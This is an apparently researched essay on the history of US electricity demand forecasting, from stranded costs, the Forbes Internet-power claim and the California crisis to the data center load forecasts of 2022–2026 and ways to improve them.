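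States decided what households and businesses would pay, and these sums were much larger. According to Borenstein and Bushnell, most states that opened their markets planned to let utilities recover all of their stranded costs, and the others aimed for nearly all. States usually added a charge to each kWh, which customers owed no matter who sold them the power. Rhode Island set its charge at 2.8 cents, or $14 a month for a household using 500 kWh. Michigan charged only customers who switched suppliers. California's three largest utilities claimed more than $28 billion in stranded costs. PECO Energy, which serves Philadelphia, claimed $7.5 billion, and the Pennsylvania commission eventually let it recover about $5.3 billion.

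Utilities could also get much of the money at once through securitization. The utility sells bonds, and customers repay them through a charge that the state promises not to revoke. Investors accept a lower return because the charge doesn't depend on the utility's finances. Repaying $1 billion over ten years takes about $163 million a year at 10% interest and $139 million at 6.5%. Hall reports that the California commission expected $7.4 billion of these bonds to save customers up to $970 million. Opponents called them "nuclear mistake bonds" because customers got a small rate cut in exchange for guaranteeing payment for plants of little value to them.

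Utilities argued that customers should cover the losses on bad investments because commissions had approved nearly all of the investments and had limited what investors could earn on the good ones. Some economists added that investors who weren't repaid would demand higher returns on the next plant. Opponents replied that regulation had promised investors only a fair chance to recover their costs, and that utilities had seen competition coming for years. Cohen thought the economic arguments on both sides were weak, because paying a utility for a past investment need not change how it runs its plants now. That left mainly a question of fairness, and legislatures mostly sided with the utilities.

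The calculation of stranded costs depended on a forecast of power prices, which was also wrong. Natural gas prices nearly tripled in the first half of the 2000s. Gas plants usually set the market price, so the owners of nuclear and coal plants could charge far more for power that cost them no more to make. Borenstein and Bushnell write that by 2007 many of the supposedly stranded plants were "tremendously profitable." Customers had paid for these plants' loss of value, but the owners, some of whom had bought them from utilities, kept the gain. In many of the restructured states, customers therefore bore the losses and missed the gains, an outcome the Supreme Court had worried in *Duquesne* might befall investors.

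### Half the grid for the Internet

In May 1999, while states were settling these bills, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that the country would soon need far more power plants. They wrote that the Internet used 290 billion kWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that the share rose to 13% when all other computers and chips were included. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade.

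*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprinted the Forbes article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week, which comes to 624 kWh a year. They raised this to about 1,000 kWh, apparently because office computers ran longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, and colleagues in industry and government replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. But they also estimated that the average office PC, with its monitor and printer, averaged 60 watts over the whole year, or 526 kWh. The yearly figure in Forbes was therefore about double what it should have been for an office PC, a much smaller error than the one in wattage.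 Huber and Mills had also counted twice as many business PCs as existed.

Most of the disputed electricity was for the servers, routers and other equipment that PCs connected to. In *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) reviewed the longer report that the article drew on and, where they had measurements, used them in place of its assumptions. This cut the estimated total by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity.

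Mills defended the estimate before Congress in February 2000. He testified that over three-quarters of the Internet's electricity went to hardware other than PCs, and that federal statistics counted this hardware under "other," a category that exceeded 300 billion kWh in commercial buildings. Koomey (2000) replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that nearly two-thirds of the category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. That left a little over 100 billion kWh for everything else in the category, including medical equipment, service stations and cash machines, while Mills's estimate required about 220 billion kWh for Internet hardware alone.

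Both sides had sponsors with an interest in the answer. Mills advised the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association, while the Environmental Protection Agency, which promoted efficient office equipment, paid for Koomey's work. However, Koomey had better data, including the national totals. Growth in US electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year since, even though the Internet had spread and the economy had sped up. Koomey calculated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power needed to manufacture the equipment. A decade later, data centers used about 2% of the grid's power, whereas Huber and Mills had expected the digital economy to use half by then.

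It is hard to show that any utility built a particular plant because of the Forbes article. Still, Koomey complained that the article's numbers had become conventional wisdom and that the press kept repeating them after the rebuttals. Utilities were also getting enormous requests for power from data center developers, which made the numbers easier to believe.

### Metering a data center

Owners treated their power use as a trade secret, so outsiders could not check the requests. Mitchell-Jackson, Koomey and colleagues published the first public measurements in *Data center power requirements* (2003). They got into a Silicon Valley data center by agreeing to mask confidential details and share their full results with the owner.

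In January 2001, the researchers read the voltage and current on the units that distributed power to the racks and found that the computers were drawing 432 kilowatts. The active computer rooms covered 2,555 square meters, so the computers used 169 watts per square meter. The owner had designed the rooms for 646 watts per square meter, almost four times as much. They then added cooling, lighting and electrical losses, using equipment readings, drawings and manufacturers' specifications. Their total for the whole building was 1.4 megawatts, which matched the utility's bill. About 0.9 megawatts of that served the data center, and most of the rest went to parts of the building that had been in use before the data center arrived.

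Outsiders' estimates could be wrong by far more than a factor of four. Reporters and planners often cited a density of about 1,100 watts per square meter. Multiplying this by the building's entire floor area gives 12.5 MW, 14 times what the data center used. The 1,100 watts might describe a single rack, while most of the floor held offices, corridors and unfinished space.

The design figure was high partly because engineers sized circuits for the maximum power printed on each machine's label, although network equipment typically drew about 30% of that. The electrical and mechanical engineers then each added a safety margin to numbers that already included one. Customers had also filled only a third of the rack capacity in the active rooms, although they had leased all the space, and 47% of the racks the team inspected held no working equipment.

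The empty racks account for much of the gap. If customers had filled all of them with similar machines, the density would have tripled to about 507 watts per square meter, or 78% of the design value. A utility that had planned for only a quarter of what the owner requested would have been relying on the racks staying empty. January 2001 was also early in the dot-com crash, a bad time to judge how full a data center would become. Bills from four other data centers suggested that three used about as much power per square meter of computer room as this one and the fourth only about a quarter as much, but those bills were from around the same time, the end of 2000.

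The same paper warned that developers might be applying to several utilities for a single project. The developers of a proposed data center in Sacramento had told the local utility they needed 50 to 60 MW, about as much as all other growth in demand in the area in an average year. One duplicate request of that size could double a utility's forecast growth for the year.

### A shortage in California

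California was short of power at the time, and the Sacramento Bee reported in 2000 that high-tech demand was making the crisis worse. But Berkeley Lab researchers estimated that all U.S. data centers together needed at most 475 MW, according to *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than Expected* in Engineered Systems. That was about 1% of California's peak demand.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) traces the crisis to strained power supplies across the West and to flaws in how California had opened its market. One flaw was how utilities collected stranded costs. The state froze retail rates, and utilities put whatever remained after paying for wholesale power, wires and other services toward their old investments. If the frozen rate left 6 cents per kWh to buy power, a utility kept 3 cents when the market price was 3 cents and lost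 9 cents when it was 15 cents.

In the summer of 2000, California's wholesale power prices soared. Hot weather had raised demand, a dry winter had reduced hydropower, gas was expensive, and some sellers used the scarcity to push prices up further. The legislature had set up the rate freeze to deal with a surplus and compensate the utilities, but in the shortage it kept them from passing their higher costs on to customers. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt, Southern California Edison nearly did, and customers faced rolling blackouts. The state began buying power itself, and ratepayers spent nearly two decades repaying the bonds it sold to cover the cost.

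### Fiber and gas plants at investors' expense

The Forbes article also repeated a popular claim that web traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic had grown about that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year after that.

Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber for the faster growth. Engineers learned to send many more colors of light through each strand, which multiplied the capacity of fiber already in the ground. By the early 2000s, companies were using only a few percent of the long-distance fiber they had laid, and the price of sending data had collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt. A buyer later took a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom, which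 had done much to spread the traffic claim and had falsified its accounts, filed in July.

Independent power companies made a similar mistake with gas plants. From 1999 to 2006, the United States added a net total of more than 250 GW of gas-fired capacity, at a cost of over $240 billion, according to *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets* (Hill, 2016). Much of it belonged to competitive generators, known as "merchant" companies. Many of these companies had no long-term contracts for their power, David Dismukes of Louisiana State University recalled in *As Independent Merchants Reorganize, Power Market Sees Sparks Fly*, an article in Engineering News-Record.

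Builders had some reason to expect growth, because the economy was strong and utilities had built little in the 1990s while they used up their old surplus. But too many companies responded. A 500 MW plant is a good investment in a region that needs 2 GW, but not if developers build ten of them, and each developer could see the shortage more easily than the others' plans. Hill calls this a coordination failure and adds that cheap credit and a tendency to copy other developers made it worse.

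Hill compared states that had opened their markets with those that hadn't, adjusting for fuel prices and growth in electricity sales. Opening the market went with about 600 MW of extra capacity per state each year from 2000 to 2006. The raw figures for combined-cycle plants, the main type in the boom, show how sudden it was:

| New combined-cycle capacity | 1990–1999 | 2000–2006 | 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
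| States that opened their markets | 8.4 GW | 129.4 GW | 17.1 GW |
| Southern states that did not | 5.0 GW | 45.1 GW | 21.1 GW |
| Other states that did not | 1.2 GW | 16.3 GW | 4.9 GW |

Southern states that kept traditional regulation also added nine times as much capacity as in the decade before, so open markets can't fully explain the increase. But sales growth can't explain the difference between the traditionally regulated and restructured states, and capacity in the restructured states rose to a record level relative to electricity sales.

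Some analysts foresaw problems. In ENR's *Power Reaches High Plateau*, Christopher Ellinghaus of Williams Capital Group called it virtually impossible to build 400 GW of new merchant capacity soon. Fueling even 300 GW of gas plants would have taken over 50% more gas than the country was using. Ellinghaus still expected 46 GW of additions in 2001 and up to 53 GW in 2002, because those plants were already under construction or close to it.

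The shakeout began in late 2001, when recession slowed demand just as the new plants opened. Rising gas prices then made the plants expensive to run. Mirant went bankrupt in 2003. Calpine, which ENR reported was the country's largest merchant generator with 27 GW, followed in December 2005. Shareholders and lenders took most of the losses, and some utilities bought plants cheaply. Entergy, which serves several southern states, bought the nearly new 718 MW Perryville plant in Louisiana for $170 million, half of what it had cost to build. Entergy's customers benefited from the discount because others had borne the loss from the bad forecast.

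The loss to society as a whole was smaller than the bankruptcies suggest, because most of the gas plants still worked even though companies had lost money on them. Hill estimates the loss to society at $11.2 billion from 1998 to 2013, less than 5% of what companies had spent on the plants.

The surplus fiber and gas plants were both put to use later, for similar reasons. Both last for decades and cost little to keep idle compared with what they cost to build. New owners who bought them cheaply could make money at prices that had ruined the builders. Demand also came from sources the builders had not expected. Online video and cloud computing filled the fiber, and its owners could increase its capacity by replacing the electronics at each end. After 2008, shale drilling lowered the price of gas, and utilities began to burn it in place of coal. The average combined-cycle plant ran at about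 35% of its capacity in 2005 and 56% in 2015. AI chips may be worth running for only a few years, which is probably too short a time for unexpected demand to make use of a surplus.

### Forecasts in the flat years

The new gas plants came to run closer to capacity without much growth in total demand. Americans bought only about 1% more electricity in 2021 than in 2007. The 2008 recession cut industrial demand, factories continued to close or move abroad, and LED lamps and better appliances used less power for the same service.

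Utilities were slow to accept that demand growth had slowed, as they had been in the 1970s. In *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues at Berkeley Lab compared long-range plans that 12 western utilities filed, starting in the early 2000s, with actual demand up to 2014. They found that the utilities consistently overestimated growth. Newer plans took account of the slowdown, but their forecasts were still too high.

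An error of this kind does less damage when growth is slow. If a utility with a 10 GW peak forecasts growth of 1.5% a year and gets 0.5%, its forecast will be about 1.1 GW too high after ten years, which is equivalent to one large power plant. In the 1970s, a utility of the same size that assumed the old trend would continue would have been about 7 GW too high. Gas plants also took only a few years to build, so a utility could wait longer before deciding whether to build one.

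Carvallo and colleagues also found no direct relationship between demand growth and the capacity the utilities acquired. The utilities had tested their plans against higher and lower demand, but those tests seemed to have little influence on what they later bought, even when the forecast proved badly wrong. The researchers suspect that other factors drove the purchases, such as the need to replace old plants and meet state renewable energy targets. They recommend that utilities spend less effort on elaborate forecasting methods and more on preparing for a forecast to be wrong. The sample of 12 utilities in one part of the country is too limited to be conclusive, but it suggests that a regulator who corrects the forecast won't necessarily change what gets built.

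*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, Science, 2020) estimated that the world's data centers did about six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity, for a total of about 205 billion kWh in 2018. Others had predicted a huge rise in energy use by scaling up an old estimate in line with data traffic, which had grown more than tenfold. Masanet and colleagues instead counted the servers, storage drives and network equipment in use and estimated how much power each type drew.

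Three changes kept consumption down. Processors did more work with each unit of energy. Software let one server do jobs that had occupied several, many of which were idle most of the time. And companies moved their computing from back-office server rooms to the efficient data centers of large cloud companies, which needed fewer servers because they used each one more heavily. Citing a Berkeley Lab study, Koomey reported in *Surprise!* that nearly all growth in US server shipments after 2010 went to these very large sites.

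Computing therefore grew by about 26% a year while the energy needed for each unit of it fell by about 20% a year, and the two nearly canceled out. If the energy per unit had fallen by only 10% a year, total consumption would have risen by 14% a year and doubled in a little over five years. Some of the efficiency gain also came from companies moving out of their back-office server rooms, which each company can do only once. Masanet and colleagues thought that the remaining efficiency gains could absorb roughly one more doubling of computing, and urged governments to prepare for what would come after that.

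Growth returned quickly. US data centers used about 58 billion kWh in 2014 and 176 billion kWh, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, in 2023, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Servers with AI chips were a large part of the increase. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 485 billion kWh worldwide for 2025. That is more than twice the 2018 estimate, although the two figures come from different models. Several contributors to the 2024 report, including Koomey, had spent years showing that forecasts of rapid growth were too high.

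By 2021, predictions of a surge in computer demand had failed for two decades, so planners had good reason to distrust new ones. Even after growth returned, US electricity use rose by only 2% in 2024, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Managing Data Centers' Financial Risk* (2025) notes that this was still the fourth-largest increase in ten years. A utility in northern Virginia, where data centers cluster, could urgently need new plants and lines while most of the country saw little change.

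### Two reactors in South Carolina

Some electricity customers in South Carolina are still paying for two nuclear reactors that were planned just before demand went flat. In 2008, South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper signed a contract to build them at the V.C. Summer nuclear station, at an expected cost of about $9.8 billion. The utilities expected demand to keep growing and gas to stay expensive, but both expectations proved wrong within a few years.

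A 2007 state law had removed much of the risk that discouraged utilities from building reactors after the 1980s. Once the state commission approved the project, SCE&G could charge customers for financing costs during construction. If it abandoned the reactors, it could still recover from them what it had prudently spent. The commission approved nine rate increases for the project. Although the reactors had not produced any electricity by 2017, the increases made up about 18% of a typical household's bill that year, or $27 a month.

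Construction fell years behind schedule, and Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was building them, went bankrupt in March 2017. The owners then expected the final cost to be more than twice the original estimate, and they abandoned the project on July 31 after spending about $9 billion. Better demand forecasts alone would not have saved it, but weaker demand and cheap gas made it easier to abandon, since neither utility urgently needed the power. The former chief executive of SCE&G's parent company later went to prison for misleading investors and regulators about the project's progress.

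Several groups bore the losses. Toshiba, which owned Westinghouse, paid the utilities about $2.2 billion under a guarantee. SCE&G's shareholders lost much of the value of their company before Dominion Energy bought it in 2019. SCE&G's customers had already paid about $2 billion, and under the sale terms the commission approved, they owe about $2.3 billion more over 20 years. That averages about $150 a year until 2039 for each of roughly 750,000 customers.

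Santee Cooper has no shareholders, so roughly $4 billion of debt from the project fell to its customers, including the electric cooperatives that buy its power and the households they serve. A legal settlement gave customers $520 million, mostly from Dominion, and froze Santee Cooper's rates through 2024, but the debt remained. In October 2025, as data centers drove new interest in nuclear power, Santee Cooper chose to negotiate with the investment company Brookfield over finishing the two reactors.

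## How data center power forecasts grew, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, after 15 years of nearly flat demand, US utilities together forecast that national peak load would rise by 24 GW, or about 3%, over the next five years. A year later, they forecast a rise of 38 GW. Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* reports that John Wilson of the consulting firm Grid Strategies remembers thinking this was "huge." The five-year forecast rose to 64 GW in 2024 and to 166 GW in 2025, or 15 times the peak load of New York City.

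*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) draws most of these figures from the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file each year with federal regulators. In its breakdown, data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW total, factories for 30 GW, and oil, gas and mining for about 10 GW. The remaining 30 GW or so comes from other uses, including electric cars and heating. Texas accounts for 53 GW of the 166 GW total.

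The last jump was less sudden than it looks from the filings alone. After filing their 2024 forecasts, planners published updates that roughly doubled the expected growth, to 127 GW.

Actual electricity use has grown much more slowly, by about 2% in 2024 and again in 2025. The Energy Information Administration expects another 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). Commercial customers, which include data centers, account for most of the increase. The utilities' forecasts imply growth of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. If electricity use grows 2% a year in 2026 and 2027, it will have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the same total. That is faster than the 7.4% average of the 1960s, when Americans were installing air conditioning.

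Data centers still use only about a twentieth of US electricity, so national totals can hide their rapid growth. A 25% increase in their use adds little more than 1% to the total. S&P Global estimates that the grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, grew by 25% in 2025, to about 64 GW. Its forecast published that June was 58 GW. Utilities' recent forecasts have also been too low. In 2022, utilities expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW in three years, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that it grew by 25 GW.

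### From 10 GW of requests to a planning number

Utilities traditionally forecast demand from population, economic activity and the weather. This works poorly when a single new customer can use as much power as a city, so they now also count large projects one at a time, which forecasters call a bottom-up method. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, reviewed more than two dozen such forecasts for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit that works on grid engineering. They recommend that a utility estimate five things about each project:

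- whether the developer will finish it
- when it will open
- how much of the requested power it will use at full size
- how quickly it will reach that size
- how steadily it will draw power

Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests for service by 2030. Customers have signed contracts for 2 GW, control a site and have paid for an engineering study for another 3 GW, and are only inquiring about the remaining 5 GW. The utility first sorts the requests into these groups by how firmly the customers have committed, then gives each group a probability of completion, called the realization rate. It then allows for delays and for the ramp, the months or years a data center takes to fill with computers. Finally, it reduces the requested power to what each site is likely to draw at its peak.

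| Stage | Requested | Chance of completion | Share of full size by 2030 | Peak draw as share of request | Added to 2030 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 2 GW | 90% | 90% | 67% | 1.1 GW |
| Site and paid study | 3 GW | 50% | 60% | 67% | 0.6 GW |
| Inquiry only | 5 GW | 10% | 30% | 67% | 0.1 GW |
| **Total** | **10 GW** | | | | **1.8 GW** |

The utility would add 1.8 GW to its peak forecast and, with a 15% reserve margin, plan for about 2.1 GW of capacity. The chances of completion and the ramp in this example are invented, but the 67% is real. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports it as the average that the California utility PG&E found when it compared its data centers' peak loads with their rated size. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports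 that the Texas grid operator found data centers reached only about half of what they had requested. At that rate, the same 10 GW of requests would add 1.3 GW.

To know how much fuel and energy it needs, the utility also has to estimate the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. Duke Energy plans for 80% at new large customers, and Dominion measured 82% at its large data centers in Virginia. Yet the utilities' national forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for all new demand. At 80%, annual use would be about 230 billion kWh lower for the same 166 GW of peak growth. That difference is more than all US data centers used in 2024. Electric heating explains some of the high load factor, because it raises energy use without raising the summer peak. But Wilson and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that data centers run at nearly full power all year, and they suspect that some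 forecasters do.

Utilities differ most in how they treat uncertain projects. AEP Ohio counts only customers with signed agreements, so it would exclude 8 of the 10 GW in the example. Georgia Power runs thousands of simulations in which any project may go to another utility, open late or use less power than requested. It then plans for the median result. Dominion combines high and low cases into a middle one.

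A single planning number doesn't show how widely demand can vary when projects are few and large. Suppose a utility has ten requests of 1 GW each, each with a 30% chance of being built. On average it will serve 3 GW, but there is a 15% chance that developers finish one project or none, and a 15% chance that they finish five or more. Under the rule planners derived after the 1970s, a utility for which a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus should prepare for 4 GW. The real range is wider because these odds treat the projects as independent, when a slump in AI investment would end many of them at once.

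### Why the count comes out too high or too low

Developers still apply to several utilities for the same project. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this rational risk management when prices and connection dates are uncertain. Suppose a developer asks three utilities to serve one 300 MW data center. If each utility gives it a 50% chance, their forecasts together include 450 MW. But if the project has a 60% chance of completion and is equally likely to go to any of the three, each should give it a 20% chance, for a total of 180 MW.

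Most developers don't tell utilities about their alternative sites, but a utility could still avoid this error by using the share of similar past projects that ended up in its territory. If that share is a fifth, it already accounts for the projects that went elsewhere. But few utilities have enough history to calculate such a rate, and an old rate becomes too high if developers start applying in more places.

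Inexperienced developers add to the uncertainty. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that companies that had never built a data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. Igal Feibush, who runs a development company in Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the vast majority of proposals would fall through because many of their backers don't know what it takes to build a data center.

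Requests are also larger than the power a site will draw. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update of Berkeley Lab's 2024 study, estimates that data centers use on average about half of their connection capacity, because they need spare equipment and room for maintenance. This fits the other measurements, since a data center whose peak is 67% of its rated size, and whose average use is 80% of that peak, uses 54% of its rated size on average. The gap may narrow because operators are trying to use more of their capacity. A utility that keeps applying the old discount would then forecast too little demand.

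Small errors in each step multiply. If the chance of completion, the ramp and the share of requested power are each 20% too high, the forecast is 73% too high.

The bottom-up method can also miss demand. A developer who wants to open a data center in 2032 may not apply until 2029, so today's requests include few projects for the years after 2030. A utility that counts only signed contracts will forecast that growth stops in a few years, even if the industry is expanding fast. Bessasparis and colleagues therefore add an estimate of unannounced projects, based on economic and population trends. PacifiCorp, which serves six western states, has stopped including new data centers in its forecast because it expects them to bring their own power supply.

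Forecasters may also update too slowly. The consulting firm McKinsey published three forecasts of US data center capacity in 2024, each higher than the last. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 rose by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) reports that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, has more than doubled its 2024 estimate. Announcements are weak evidence of demand, though. Developers may announce more projects because forecasts have risen, and forecasters may then raise their numbers because of those announcements, even if there are no new customers for computing.

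Timing errors can matter as much as errors in size. For one utility, Bessasparis and colleagues compared their usual forecast with one that limited how much new load could be added. Both reached the same total by 2045, but the limited forecast was nearly 3 GW lower in 2035. A planner who used the wrong one would build several large power plants years too early or too late.

### Are there enough chips?

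A top-down check compares utilities' forecasts for AI data centers across the whole industry with global chip production. If the expected data centers would need more chips than manufacturers can make, some of those projects won't be built or won't use the power they requested.

Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' 90 GW of data center growth with other estimates. The investment bank TD Cowen had used expected chip shipments to project about 65 GW of new demand by 2030, and a database of planned projects listed about 60 GW. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities were probably overstating data center growth by roughly 25 GW, which would bring the national forecast down from 166 to 141 GW. But TD Cowen's projection dated from May 2024, before much of the rise in AI spending, and the database may have missed projects.

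London Economics, a consulting firm working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, made a similar argument in July 2025. It calculated that the data center growth in US forecasts would need about 90% of the chips the world was expected to add by 2030, although the United States had accounted for less than half of demand. BloombergNEF's later figures imply a US share of about 64%, which is higher but still below 90%. The result depends just as much on the forecast of chip production. If the world makes twice as many chips as London Economics assumed, the US would need about 45% of them.

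The Berkeley Lab model used by Smith and colleagues gives a more recent test. It counts machines and the power each draws, as Masanet and colleagues did for the 2010s, but uses forecasts of server and chip shipments to extend the count to 2030. US data centers used 192 billion kWh in 2024 by this estimate. Its central case for 2030 is 649 billion kWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range from 521 to 843 billion. Dividing the growth by the hours in a year and by a load factor of 80% gives a rough equivalent in peak load:

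| Berkeley Lab case | Use in 2030 | Growth from 2024 | Approximate peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 521 billion kWh | 329 billion kWh | 47 GW |
| Central | 649 billion kWh | 457 billion kWh | 65 GW |
| High | 843 billion kWh | 651 billion kWh | 93 GW |

The utilities' forecast of 90 GW is close to the high case, even though it covers one year less. This supports the estimate that the forecast is about 25 GW too high, but doesn't rule it out.

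The central case depends on several assumptions that could change its result. One is that all the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves go to the United States, though some do not. Another is that AI chips run for five years. A four-year life would reduce the total by 9%. The shipment forecasts are also uncertain, because buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, while expected revenue has risen, because manufacturers now sell fewer but more powerful chips. A forecaster who used the lower chip counts without updating the power each chip draws would have wrongly predicted a steep fall in power demand.

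The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 and projected that US data centers would use only about 430 billion kWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity of such long-range projections to assumptions about chip shipments. The agency's scenarios for data center electricity use worldwide in 2035 ranged from 700 billion to 1.7 trillion kWh.

By mid-2026, power looked like a tighter limit than chips. A year earlier, London Economics had found too few chips for the planned data centers. BloombergNEF calculated that expected chip sales could support 207 GW of US data center capacity by 2033 if nothing else limited construction. That was 63 GW more than it expected developers to build with the power available. The difference would disappear if companies bought fewer chips than expected, sent more of them abroad or retired old ones sooner.

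The utilities' forecasts may also exceed what the grid can connect. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Adding 90 GW in five years would require an average of 18 GW a year. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site, but a data center that generates its own power adds less to the utility's load.

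These forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. For 2025, S&P Global put US data center demand at 64 GW, while Goldman Sachs put it at 31 GW. Some analysts count the capacity of the grid connection, while others count the capacity of the computers or the power actually drawn. S&P's figure also includes cryptocurrency mines. A planner who compared one firm's current estimate with another's forecast for 2030 could calculate growth that neither firm predicted.

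### Checks from workloads and spending

Forecasters can also start with the work AI systems do, estimating how much computing customers will want and multiplying it by the energy each unit takes. These estimates are the largest source of uncertainty in the Berkeley Lab model. In the central case, servers answering users' requests run at 20% of their capacity on average and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both to 30% increases projected total data center electricity use in 2030 by 21%, with no additional servers.

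Long-range estimates of this kind are very sensitive to efficiency. If computing grows by 60% a year and the energy used per unit of computing falls by 30% a year, total energy use rises by 12% a year and reaches 1.8 times its starting level after five years. If energy per unit falls by only 20% a year, total use reaches 3.4 times its starting level. Xie and colleagues point out that better efficiency can also speed up the adoption of AI, so the two rates aren't independent. Forecasters who ignored efficiency gains in the 2010s predicted far too much demand, but anyone who assumed the gains would continue at the same pace would have missed the growth since.

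Company spending provides a cruder check on the forecasts. Barclays estimated that Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would invest about $390 billion in 2025, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). If each gigawatt of AI data center costs $40 billion, including the chips, spending that whole sum on data centers every year would add about 10 GW a year. At that price, adding 90 GW in five years would cost $720 billion a year.

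The $390 billion also pays for warehouses, foreign data centers and replacement chips, so it buys less new US capacity than this suggests. But many other companies are also building data centers, and the five companies' spending would pass $720 billion in 2027 if it kept growing at the 2025 rate. The utilities' forecast is therefore affordable only if investors keep funding rapid growth for several more years. Announced budgets don't show whether investors will, since companies can cut them long before a power plant ordered today is finished.

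### The argument over overbuilding

PPL Electric Utilities, which delivers power in central and eastern Pennsylvania, expects data centers to more than triple its peak load by 2030. Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of its parent company, told investors in November 2025 that the projects were real and that the near-term risk of overbuilding generation "simply does not exist" (Levy 2025, *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*). PPL said the projects in its forecast had contracts with financial commitments, often of tens of millions of dollars.

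Good evidence supports the near-term part of that claim. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports that the consulting firm ICF sees no spare capacity for growth after 2027 in Texas or in PJM, the grid that serves Pennsylvania and much of the rest of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Gas turbine manufacturers also have long order backlogs, which makes it hard to build too much quickly. Supporters of building argue that if utilities wait for certainty, the data centers will go elsewhere and everyone else will pay shortage prices.

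Critics doubt that anyone has checked the forecasts well enough to justify such confidence. Joe Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, told the Associated Press that nobody had looked carefully enough to know "what's speculative, what's double-counting, what's real, what's not." Consumer advocates object that households in the region already pay to secure power for data centers that don't exist. Bessasparis and colleagues expect that an "AI bust" would leave new infrastructure underused for years, and warn that plants with decades of costs left to recover could become liabilities within a few years.

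Much of this disagreement is about timing. A large gas plant ordered in 2026 will open around 2030. A shortage in 2027 is a reason to want more power now, but it is weak evidence that the plant will have customers in 2035. The contracts also offer limited reassurance. A developer who has committed $50 million has put up 2.5% of the cost of a $2 billion power plant, and may find it cheaper to abandon a bad project than to finish it.

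A forecast can also be too high for the country and too low for a particular place. Data centers cluster around a few substations. Xie and colleagues note that, as a result, errors in predicting where and when they will open do not average out. One utility may have an idle substation while a data center a few hundred miles away waits for power, and the idle capacity can't serve it unless power lines connect the two.

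### Attempts to improve the forecasts

In September 2025, David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, asked grid operators how they determine whether a project is viable and will use the power it requests. Early in 2026, the state regulators' association, NARUC, published a framework for reducing the uncertainty. According to RMI, a clean energy nonprofit, the framework mainly recommends that utilities ask large customers for stronger commitments, use the terms of those commitments in their forecasts, and regularly compare old forecasts with what happened.

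The second recommendation is to tie the forecast to signed contracts. A contract can give the utility a start date, a schedule for increasing power use and a minimum payment, which are better evidence than a developer's inquiry. The utility can count a project almost in full if the developer has put down a large deposit, and discount it if the developer has only asked about a site. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that PJM's planners slightly lowered their near-term forecast in January 2026, partly because they had vetted large projects more strictly.

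Comparing old forecasts with results should improve forecasting most in the long run, but utilities have few comparable projects to learn from. The average US data center now operating needs 30 to 60 MW, while the average one proposed in 2024 would need 300 MW. The completion rate for small projects may not apply to much larger ones, which need more money and often have less experienced developers.

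Some states have given regulators more information. Partly because of PPL's projections, Pennsylvania lawmaker Danilo Burgos proposed giving utility regulators more power to examine how utilities forecast demand. The state's Load Forecast Accountability Act now gives its utility commission access to contracts between utilities and their customers. It also encourages the commission to work with PJM and other states to find projects that appear in more than one forecast. A Texas law requires developers to disclose their other requests for power in the state, but not requests in other states such as Ohio.

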